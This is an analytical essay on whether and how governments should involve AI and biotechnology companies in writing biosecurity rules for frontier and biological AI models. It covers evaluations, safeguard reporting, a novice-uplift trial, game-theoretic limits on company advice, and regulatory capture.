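# Involving AI and Biotechnology Companies in Writing National Rules for Frontier and Biological AI Models

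## What is being proposed, and which companies does it concern?

Governments have begun to write rules for the most capable artificial intelligence models, partly because they worry that one could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the people who know how these models behave work for the companies that build them. Governments therefore have to decide what part those companies should play in writing the rules, since the companies also have money at stake.

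In *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (December 2025), INHR and its co-signatories urge governments to involve AI and biotechnology companies in "analysis and deliberations" about future national measures, including codes of conduct and "any necessary regulations". This is the fourth of twenty recommendations. INHR is a non-governmental organisation registered in the United States with a branch in Geneva, and "AIxBio" means the convergence of AI and biotechnology.

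### The proposal

For both general-purpose and biological models, INHR also wants the measures to include standards for safety evaluations, which are tests that a developer or an outside party runs on a finished model before its release. It also wants "responsible scaling programs" built around capability thresholds. In these programs, developers plan in advance what they will do if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, at which they must apply stronger safeguards or stop. For biological models, INHR also suggests a biosecurity risk assessment before anyone develops the model. Biosecurity covers measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents and of the knowledge needed to make them. INHR says the standards "should" be part of the measures, but only that this early assessment "could" be.

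The phrase "analysis and deliberations" would include company representatives in the discussion, but it does not give them a role in drafting the rules or a vote on them. INHR does not specify which companies would take part, at what stage, or alongside whom, or how officials should handle conflicts of interest. The phrase "any necessary regulations" also leaves open whether regulation is necessary, so on a natural reading the companies could take part in the debate over whether to regulate at all, which is a larger role than advising on how to do it.

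Recommendation 11, by contrast, asks governments to consider mandates and incentives where competition between companies keeps good safety practice from spreading voluntarily. INHR attaches the condition that governments weigh public safety against the risk of suppressing innovation. Suppose two developers would each accept a month of biosecurity testing before release, provided the other did the same. Whichever skips the tests reaches customers first, so each has a reason to skip them. A legal duty on both would remove that reason, but a voluntary code would not. Some companies might use their seat to ask for a mandate, since it would bind their rivals too, while others would argue against one.

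Under recommendation 14, governments should assess the risks and design their policies with input from AI developers, biosafety and biosecurity experts, intelligence agencies and public health officials. This list omits biotechnology companies, which INHR names in recommendation 4, and the text does not explain why. Under recommendation 7, governments should also oversee red-teaming, which means probing a model as an attacker would, or build their own capacity for it. The position as a whole is fairly moderate, because companies are only one of several groups of advisers, and the state has its own tests and the option of compulsion.

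### Who wrote it and who signed it

The recommendations grew out of a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts that INHR runs with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. The dialogue mainly concerns the safety of military AI. Retired generals, diplomats, subject experts and "private sector professionals" from thirteen countries take part. In May 2024 it set up a working group on AI and biotechnology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online, and then through 2025 alongside larger gatherings in Geneva and Shanghai. Members spoke as individuals, and INHR cautions that the text may not reflect every member's views. CNAS experts helped with the drafting, but CNAS has a policy of not giving endorsements. The charity Founders Pledge provided the funding.

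Fourteen organisations endorsed the December text. Four are universities or academic units: the Tianjin University Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, St Petersburg State University, and a photosynthesis laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Eight more are policy, research or philanthropic bodies: INHR itself, the Council on Strategic Risks and Sentinel Bio from the United States; Concordia AI and the Horizon Insights Center from China; the United Services Institution of India; the Swiss-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science; and CECIDE, based in Guinea and Switzerland.

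The two remaining names may belong to companies. "Ailurus Ltd (UK)" is probably Ailurus Bio, although the only evidence for the match is the name. In its advertisement *R & D Intern*, Ailurus Bio offers interns the use of its synthetic biology laboratory, and BounceWatch's business directory entry *Ailurus Bio* gives 2022 as the firm's founding year. The other name, Alethia XAI of Poland, is harder to identify. "XAI" is a common abbreviation for "explainable AI", and nothing links the organisation to xAI, Elon Musk's company.

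No frontier developer, large biotechnology firm or well-known seller of synthetic DNA signed. None is listed in an undated and probably later copy of INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* either, which drops St Petersburg State University and adds two policy groups, Pour Demain and AI Safety Asia. Companies were also absent from the launch. According to the announcement, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity & Recommendations for Governments* (2025), the speakers at the Palais des Nations on 12 December came from Tianjin, Johns Hopkins, the Indian institution and INHR, and those same partners co-sponsored the event with CECIDE.

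Recommendation 4 therefore does not come from an industry seeking a role for itself, although some company views may have reached the draft through the private-sector participants, whom INHR does not name. The signatures are also not evidence that frontier developers or large biotechnology firms want that role, or would accept the evaluations and thresholds that come with it. The call is not unusual. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, likewise appeals in its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* to governments, industry, academia, philanthropy and civil society to develop governance together.

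### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of tasks. INHR takes its definition of the term from the EU's AI Act. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and its maker is called a frontier developer.

A biological AI model is trained substantially on biological data, such as genomes or protein structures, and meant for biological tasks. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article for the vaccine alliance Gavi, explains that a genome language model learns patterns in genetic code much as a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. One such model, Evo 2, learned from trillions of DNA building blocks from many forms of life. Researchers can use such models to generate possible new sequences.

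General-purpose and biological models raise different problems, although the line between them is not sharp. A general-purpose model answers in plain language and can explain a method or suggest why an experiment failed, so the main fear is that more people will be able to attempt something dangerous. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can train it to refuse certain requests and can watch for suspicious accounts. A biological model typically returns a sequence or a structure, which is of little use to someone without training and a laboratory, so the fear is more about what a skilled person might make with it. Refusals are also harder to design for biological models, because a request for a harmful protein may look much like a request for a useful one.

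*Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (Kuiken, 2023), a report for the United States Congress, describes how researchers retrained a drug-development model to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' criteria, including the nerve agent VX. Making a weapon would take much more than a list of molecules. But the harmful search used the same technology as the beneficial one, so restrictions meant to prevent misuse can also hinder useful research. The report notes that limits on access, training data or what a model may do could each reduce a biological design tool's capabilities.

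The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *AIxBio* says rules should address at least two harms. First, a model could make it much easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories and that could start a pandemic. Second, a model could help create new variants of pathogens, or entirely new biological constructs, that could start one. Both harms include outbreaks among animals and plants. Either harm could involve general-purpose or biological models, especially once a general-purpose model can operate a biological one for a user. INHR therefore wants governments to distinguish between the two kinds when they design policy, and to test models, robots and other tools in combination.

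INHR's scope depends heavily on the phrase "capabilities of concern", which INHR does not define. Its glossary counts epidemiological datasets as biological data, so a model that forecasts the flu season would qualify as a biological AI model, though presumably nobody wants it to undergo a weapons assessment. A list of capabilities of concern would separate such models from those that need assessment, and drawing up that list is among the first tasks on which a government would want technical advice.

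### Four groups of companies

"AI and biotechnology companies" covers firms with little in common, so it helps to sort them into four groups when writing rules. These groups are not INHR's own.

| Group | What its firms do | Where INHR's recommendations reach them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Build general-purpose models at or near the highest capability | Evaluations before deployment and capability thresholds (4); government red-teaming (7) |
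| Makers of biological AI models | Train models on genomes, protein structures and similar data | Risk assessment before development (4); possible limits on open release (10) |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA | Make DNA and RNA to order, or sell desktop machines that make them | Checks on orders and customers (16) |
| Drug and biotechnology firms that use the models | Apply models, often other people's, to research and product development | A national policy framework that also guides life scientists who use AI tools (12) |

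These companies have different interests. A frontier developer would pay for evaluations of its own products. A drug company that only uses a model would not pay for them directly, but it loses out if the developer withdraws a useful function or restricts who may have it. A DNA seller turns digital designs into physical samples, so it is responsible for synthesis screening, which means checking what customers order and who they are. Some makers of biological models are universities or non-profit institutes, and a government that invites only companies will miss them.

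The groups also overlap through ownership and investment. TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity* reports that OpenAI, a frontier developer, led the first funding round of a company that plans to map biological threats from AI and prepare medical countermeasures in advance. OpenAI's Startup Fund had earlier invested in Valthos, which makes biosecurity software. Officials who invited one firm from each group to get independent views could end up hearing from a company and its investor.

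### Codes, regulations and the Tianjin precedent

The companies' role also depends on the kind of rule the government has in mind. A code of conduct is a written set of norms that companies or scientists agree to follow, without legal force. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study that compares eight codes for biologists, notes that such norms often go beyond legal requirements. Binding regulation imposes duties on companies whether or not they agree, with penalties for failing to meet them. A co-regulatory code falls between the two: the state sets the aims and keeps the final say, while companies help write the detailed rules. One example is the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that spells out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. INHR mentions codes of conduct and regulations but not co-regulatory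 codes.

*Pathogen Security* makes the usual case for codes. Guidelines are easy to revise as scientific judgements of risk change, and a profession that acts early can avoid restrictive legislation. Avoiding legislation benefits the profession, but whether it also benefits the public depends on how good the code is.

INHR's chosen precedent, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, is purely a code of conduct. The Guidelines grew out of a draft code that China and Pakistan proposed in 2015 under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP, a federation of more than 140 academies) reworked the draft, according to the IAP's *Biological Weapons Convention Should Endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. They liaised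 closely with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the IAP's *IAP Endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* (2023) describes drafts of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in early 2021, an online workshop in April with 21 experts from 15 countries, and a second in May at which the participants agreed on the text. When China's ambassador sent the Guidelines to the United Nations that autumn, he instead described the experts as "scientists from 21 countries" (Zhang, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021). Industry had some part in the work. China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021) records that the two workshops included scientists from companies as well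 as universities.

The result is ten short principles. Scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes, know and obey the relevant laws, look for biosecurity risks at every stage of a project, and weigh benefit against harm when they publish. Institutions should set up ways to monitor and reduce risks, and should train their staff. The principles use "should" and "encouraged" throughout and include no tests, thresholds or penalties.

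The Guidelines are quite a good precedent for AI models in one respect, because their second principle encourages scientists and their professional bodies to contribute to legislation, which is close to what INHR wants from companies. They also show that Chinese and American institutions can agree on a text. Two of the three organisations behind them endorsed INHR's recommendations, so the endorsers are partly citing their own work. But the Guidelines address scientists and name no duties for companies. A footnote extends the word "scientists" to people in private-sector research and management, so it covers a company's biologists, and Johns Hopkins describes the principles as applicable in industrial settings. However, firms decide whether to release a model or delay it for another month of testing, often under the competitive pressure that worries INHR in recommendation 11, and a norm of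 individual conscience has only a weak influence on that decision.

### Degrees of involvement

"Involve" can mean at least four things, in rising order of company influence. A government can consult companies by publishing a question or a draft and inviting replies, which officials may ignore. American agencies routinely take such comments from anyone, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists several of its own from 2024 and 2025. Companies can also work with the drafters, seeing the text before the public does and proposing wording, while officials decide what goes in. They can share the decision, either through a formal vote or because a voluntary code has little effect unless they sign it, which gives them a veto in practice. Or they can write their own rules, with the state at most approving the result. INHR's phrase "analysis and deliberations" covers consultation and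 could extend to working with the drafters. It does not support shared decisions or self-written rules, where the danger of regulatory capture, the steering of rules toward the industry's interest and away from the public's, is easiest to see. A government that adopted recommendation 4 would have to choose a degree of involvement for each group of companies and each kind of rule. It could reasonably let DNA sellers help draft a screening standard while only consulting frontier developers on the penalties they would face.

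## What do companies know that governments need, and how far can their advice be trusted?

A rule on dangerous capabilities depends on what models can do, how well their safeguards hold, who tries to misuse them and what compliance would cost. Developers know many of these facts, and outsiders would need a long time to find them out, if they could at all. The usual argument for involving companies in rule-making is that governments should therefore write better rules if they consult them. This conclusion is the weak point, because it assumes that companies will answer informatively when their answers help decide how strictly they are regulated.

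### What developers know

A developer tests its model before release, often in versions the public never sees, such as one without the filters that block dangerous questions. It knows both the scores and how hard its testers tried, which matters because a low score can come from a weak model or from a half-hearted test. After release, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can see which accounts ask for help with pathogens and how often the filters block those requests. Officials learn of such cases only if the company reports them or the police come across one. A developer that lets people download its model cannot see what they do with their copies.

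Companies can also tell officials how a rule would affect their business. A developer can estimate how many weeks a round of tests would add to a launch and how many customers would lose a function they use. A DNA seller knows how many orders its screening flags and how many of those turn out to be harmless. Officials need such figures to weigh safety against innovation, as INHR asks them to. But companies can inflate these figures more easily than test results, because any estimate of a rule's effects depends partly on how the company predicts it will respond.

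A company can hold the relevant data and still not know the answer a government needs. Developers increasingly rely on safeguards to limit biological misuse, but *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, finds "no agreed way to judge" whether these safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how they should tighten as models become more capable.

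Suppose one developer reports that its filter stops 99% of harmful requests, and another reports 95%. If each company wrote its own test prompts, the figures don't show which filter is better, because the first company may have used easier prompts. The first company's filter may also refuse a vaccine researcher's ordinary questions, which the 99% figure would not measure.

GovAI wants developers to report against shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and a count of the harmless prompts that safeguards wrongly block. They would also report how easily users can bypass a safeguard and how the model performs once they have. Since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms, it would report separately on each major form of deployment. It would also explain how its safeguards strengthen as the model gives more biological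 help, and how it reassesses them after new findings. To protect useful science, GovAI recommends trusted access, which means releasing a model's most sensitive abilities only to vetted users, with extra oversight wherever the developer relaxes its restrictions.

Even this would not settle whether a given deployment is safe. Today's evaluations mostly cover the model itself and leave out much of the protection around it, such as access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI only sketches how evaluators might combine all of these into "safeguard levels".

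Without a common measure, a company cannot tell a government whether its safeguards are good enough. The government can more usefully ask for test prompts, logs and records of failures, and for help designing the measure. But each developer will tend to favour the benchmark on which its own filter does well, so officials need to involve several companies and some outsiders when they choose a benchmark.

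### A trial that an agency could use

Some of the evidence that governments need does not exist until someone pays for an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether general-purpose models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates and none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 used the internet with such models blocked.

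The participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch hazardous questions, so filtering could not explain a weak result.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. On cell culture alone the model group did better, at 68.8% against 55.3%, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that access to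 the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes both a slight hindrance and a more than doubled chance of success. The model group also tended to get further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

If an agency set a capability threshold at, say, a threefold increase in a beginner's chance of success, the trial would be decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of it. But a company opposed to a rule could cite the main result, and a campaign group could cite the 1.4 figure. The trial was also too small, because the tasks proved harder than expected. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and specialists and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates the team found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling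 of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran this trial, but companies were closely involved. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, which is the frontier developers' industry body; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation; and Sentinel Bio, which endorsed INHR's recommendations. Staff at six companies, including the three whose models the participants used, helped with study design and operations. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication.

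Biasing the result would have been difficult. The team registered its main measure before the participants started, an independent statistician assigned the groups, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The analysis code is public. But these protections do not cover the decision to publish. An outsider cannot tell how the board would have handled an alarming result. The board might have had a good reason to withhold one, since an account of how a chatbot helped someone make a virus could itself be dangerous. A government that relied on such trials would probably want a right to see the results whatever the board decided.

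### How bias reduces the value of advice

Officials cannot scrutinise much of what a company tells them in a meeting as they could a published trial, and the company will often want a weaker rule than the public interest calls for. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from such an adviser. In their model, the adviser in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the formulas for a simple version in which the adviser wants more of something than the decision-maker does. A regulated company wants less strictness than the government does, so the figures here are the mirror image of theirs.

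Let the right strictness of a rule be a number between 0 (no rule) and 1 (the strictest possible). The company knows this number, while the government knows only that every value is equally likely. The government chooses a strictness, and its loss is the square of its error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The company's loss is calculated the same way, but from a point that is lower than the right strictness by an amount b. If the right strictness is 0.7 and b is 0.1, the company would like 0.6. Both sides know b. The company's advice takes no money or effort to give and nobody can verify it, so economists call it cheap talk.

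Without any advice the government would do best to choose 0.5, and its expected squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083.

Exact advice does not help, because the government could not believe it. If the government did believe it, the company would name a number 0.1 below the right one. If the government then corrected for this by adding 0.1, the company would go 0.2 below, and so on without end.

Vague advice can be credible. Suppose the company says only "strict" or "lenient". The government can trust the answer only if the company has no reason to lie, and with b at 0.1 this puts the dividing line between the two answers at 0.7. If the company says "lenient", the government knows that the right strictness lies between 0 and 0.7 and chooses the middle, 0.35. If the company says "strict", the government chooses 0.85, the middle of the range from 0.7 to 1. When the right value is exactly 0.7,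 the company wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from either rule, so it gains nothing by lying. When the right value is 0.8, the company wants 0.7 and prefers the stricter rule, and when it is 0.6, the company wants 0.5 and prefers the looser one.

A line at 0.5 would fail, although it looks more natural. The government would choose 0.25 if the company said "lenient" and 0.75 if it said "strict". A company that knew the right value was 0.55 would want 0.45. That is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so the company would say "lenient" even though the honest answer was "strict".

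With the line at 0.7, the two words reduce the expected squared error from 0.083 to 0.031, which is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12. More generally, a company can send at most N different credible messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. The expected squared error is then 1/(12N²) + (N²−1)b²/3. The advice loses its value quickly as b grows:

| Gap between company and government (b) | Credible messages | Expected squared error |
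|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

When b is 0.25 or more, there is only one message, so the company says the same thing whatever it knows and the government learns nothing by asking. The other rows show best cases, because the government may ignore advice it could have used. Jain and Roy point out that both sides prefer the outcome with more messages. The company, too, loses when the government has to guess, so it has a reason to be believable.

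Officials learn more when a company concedes that its own product needs a strict rule than when it says a lenient one will do, because "strict" covers only three tenths of the scale and "lenient" covers the other seven tenths.

The gap b also varies with the question and the timing. A developer has little reason to mislead officials about the best format for incident reports, but a strong reason to mislead them about whether launches should wait for tests. In Jain and Roy's example, a manager's account of local conditions becomes less credible when demand looks strong, because she then has more to gain from exaggerating. By the same reasoning, a developer's assurances may deserve less trust just before a lucrative launch.

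### What can make the advice better

One remedy is to consult an adviser who leans the other way. Suppose the government also hears from a safety organisation that knows the same facts as the developer but wants a rule 0.1 stricter than the right one. In one stable outcome, the developer says "strict" only when the right value is above 0.8, and the organisation says "lenient" only when it is below 0.2. The government then chooses 0.1 if both say "lenient", 0.9 if both say "strict", and 0.5 if they disagree. Neither adviser gains by lying, and the expected squared error falls from 0.031 to about 0.019. Lu (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting, where it helps to consult advisers whose biases are small and opposite. He also shows that the advisers will still not reveal everything if each observes the facts with some error.

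Two advisers can correct each other only if both know the facts. A safety organisation that has never seen a developer's test results can dispute the developer's claims but can't correct them. A rival developer might know enough to do so, but it will often have the same bias. Officials could help by showing the data to outside experts under a duty of confidentiality.

A government can also commit in advance to letting the company choose within limits, an arrangement that Jain and Roy compare with cheap talk. In the example above, it could let the company choose any strictness of at least 0.1. The company would usually choose a rule 0.1 too weak, and the expected squared error would be about 0.009, well below the 0.031 from advice. The government accepts a small, steady error in exchange for the benefit of everything the company knows. A law that sets minimum safeguards and lets developers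 decide how far to exceed them has roughly this form. This approach works well only if b is small, and the government must know b to set the right minimum.

Verification can do more than either remedy. Suppose that a company could prove how strict a rule should be by handing over its test results, and that the government knows these results exist. A company whose results justify a lenient rule will show them. If a company shows nothing, officials will infer that its results point to a stricter rule, so a company with middling results will prefer to show them too. The same reasoning applies to progressively worse results, until officials take silence to mean the worst. The government does not need the power to compel disclosure, but it does need to know which tests the company ran. Companies could register their evaluations before running them, as Hong and colleagues did with their trial,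 which would make bad results harder to hide.

Sobel and Crawford's model leaves out too much for its numbers to be read as estimates. Its adviser knows the right answer, whereas a developer may be guessing, like the forecasters who expected far more beginners to succeed in the laboratory trial than did. A real rule has many parts, and officials do not know how far a company's interests differ from their own, which the model calls b. But companies deal with the same officials for years, and a firm caught misleading them will lose credibility and may face penalties, so real advice could be better than the model implies. Companies can also influence which questions officials think to ask, or overwhelm them with technical material, which is the concern behind the theory of information capture.

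How strict a rule should be depends partly on how much risk the public will accept for the sake of better medicines, and developers have no special knowledge of that. Officials who ask a company for that judgment invite it to mix its facts with its preferences. They would do better to ask what happened in the tests and then decide for themselves how strict the rule should be.

### What companies put on paper

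*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that companies and others send to American federal agencies. The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets about AI, which are the public files for proposed rules or requests for information. They set aside 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, then removed duplicates and unsuitable files, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source these comments cited and compared its output with about a hundred documents they had labelled by hand.

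Longer comments cite more, so the team compared commenters at equal length. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, and the other groups stood in these proportions to it:

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
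| Individual | 0.62 |

The difference is largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did, and civil society organisations more than three times as often. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources over three times as often as businesses did, but it is not clear that they cited more research. Companies may be leaving legal arguments to their associations.

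Tran and colleagues found that 55.8% of 779 commenters cited something from their own organisation at least once, and that no type of commenter did so reliably more than another. They had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as earlier research had found for the food industry. Thirty-eight commenters made 54.8% of the 3,817 self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions.

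When citing their own research, businesses did rely more on preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64.1% of these citations, compared with 38.5% for universities. In their discussion, Tran and colleagues also describe businesses as the group that most often refers to its own research, but their counts do not support this. Businesses' own work made up 15.6% of the research they cited, compared with 40.3% for universities.

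The researchers find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. A company that wanted to overwhelm officials with technical literature would presumably cite more of it. This reading of the data is reasonable, but citations reflect only part of the information in a comment. A developer that describes its own unpublished test results has nobody to cite, so its comment could look thin by this measure while giving officials information that no university could. The method also misses what companies say in meetings or submit in confidence, which is probably how they would share the most sensitive material on biological misuse. The researchers chose the dockets for their connection to AI, not to biology. They acknowledge that they do not know why a commenter cited a source, what the cited websites contained, or whether any of it influenced officials.

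The findings weaken one version of the information argument, that companies are the natural suppliers of research evidence. For published research, an agency would do better to ask a university. Officials do seem to want what companies could add. A survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency staff, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But an open call for comments may be a poor way to get private data from a company, because it gives the company no assurance of confidentiality and no particular reason to volunteer bad news.

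### Compulsion and government testing

Someone who opposes a formal role for companies could accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion. If developers hold facts that the government needs, a law can require them to disclose them, and the government can test the models itself. Companies would then provide evidence without taking part in the deliberations. Officials would also have less reason to worry about b, because a test they run themselves does not become less reliable when the company has more at stake.

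Outsiders can already do some of this testing. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how biosecurity specialists tested an OpenAI model with the company's filters for hazardous biological questions switched off, before the model's limited release in June 2026. They judged it highly capable on all their biology benchmarks. A government could hire such testers or train its own, and INHR's recommendation 7 suggests something similar.

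The main argument against relying on compulsion alone is that it works best when officials know what to ask for. A law can require a company to hand over every biological evaluation it has run, but officials would still need someone to explain why a score fell between two versions, or which tests the company considered and dropped. Outside testers can measure a model's capabilities, but they cannot see who tries to misuse it after release or what a two-month delay would cost. They also depend on the developer for access. SecureBio could test an unreleased model with its filters off only because OpenAI made that possible. A law could require such access, though the company's engineers would still have to set it up.

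Forcing companies to disclose every bad test result can also backfire. If each one brings a company closer to a stricter rule, the company has a reason to run fewer tests. Governments that require disclosure therefore need to require testing too. To do that, officials must decide which tests are worth running, and the developers' own scientists are among the people who know most about that.

This reply supports consulting companies but not letting them share in the decision. It also gives governments a reason to acquire the powers the critics want, because a company has less to gain from distorting its figures when it expects officials to check them.

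## How can companies bend the rules in their own favour?

A company can weaken a rule by giving officials misleading advice. It can also influence which dangers officials worry about, whose research they read, and whom they hire, and if it does this well enough, it may not need to mislead anyone.

When companies bend rules in their own favour, the result is usually called regulatory capture, though people often use the term for any rule that a big company likes. A government deciding whether to give companies a formal role needs a narrower definition, or it would have to count every useful suggestion from industry as capture.

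### What counts as capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler set out the classic argument that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In his version, established firms want strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers struggle to meet them. The public seldom fights back, since each person loses so little. If a rule earned one company an extra $33 million at the expense of 330 million Americans, each of them would lose ten cents, too little for most people to complain to an agency. Later scholars extended the idea to companies that lobby for weak rules, or for none.

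Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest called for, show that the rule moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and give evidence that the industry acted to bring about that change.

Suppose an agency proposes eight weeks of biosecurity tests before a model's release, a developer objects, and the final rule requires four. This may be regulatory capture, but there are other possible explanations. Independent testers may have told the agency that the last four weeks almost never turned up anything new, in which case four weeks could be the better rule. Or the agency may have halved the period because it lacked the staff to check the results, in which case the developer got what it wanted but didn't cause the change.

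Companies' support for a rule does not prove regulatory capture, as Tran and colleagues argue, citing Carpenter. INHR's recommendation 11 suggests an example. If two developers are each willing to test for a month provided the other does too, both may welcome a legal duty to test, which would also benefit the public.

The hard part of the test is setting the public-interest baseline. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports 14 different goals that experts named for general-purpose AI rules. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but the experts also named innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and community empowerment. The baseline is easier to set for biosecurity than for most issues because hardly anyone disputes the aim of preventing a man-made pandemic, though people disagree about how much useful research they would give up for it.

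Some researchers define capture more loosely. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched news articles about large AI events for signs of company influence. They identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The Edinburgh article uses the term for any process that leads public bodies and their rules to serve companies' interests. Under that definition, the duty to test would count as capture if the developers had lobbied for it. Officials can use a list of tactics from news coverage to learn what to watch for, but not to learn how often the tactics made a rule worse.

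### Which channels experts consider important

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly about American policy. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, and the other interviewees came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with experts from the EU or Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The table gives Wei and colleagues' count of the interviews in which experts called each channel important.

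| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems officials take up and how they see them | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, meet officials in private, testify at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or share it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
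| Media capture | Influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns, or favours to officials | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which was Stigler's original concern.

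The ranking is a rough guide. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the answers partly reflect the list. The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how far it changes a rule. Since no government in America, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI, the experts had little to say about lax enforcement, which could matter a great deal.

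### Setting the agenda

According to the interviewees, companies regularly tell American policymakers that regulation would make the country lose its race with China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects this argument. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight to dominate AI, and he thinks AI's security problems require stronger rules. Whoever is right, an official who starts from the premise of a race will treat every safeguard as harmful to national security.

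Companies can also propose rules that would bind other firms instead. At a Senate hearing in 2023, IBM's Christina Montgomery recommended "precision regulation", which would regulate particular uses of AI but not the technology itself. That would move duties from the developer of a model to the firms that apply it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines such a rule in a mathematical model. A general-purpose developer first sets a technology's safety and performance, and specialists then adapt it. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can make the product less safe than having no standard. One likely reason is that the developer can leave safety work to the specialists, who are legally required to do it. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists can improve safety and performance.

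Rules on how models are used have a further weakness in biosecurity, because a drug company would obey them but the person a government most fears would not. Even Ball (2025), who opposes a central regulator, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that targeting developers will often work better than pursuing each misuse.

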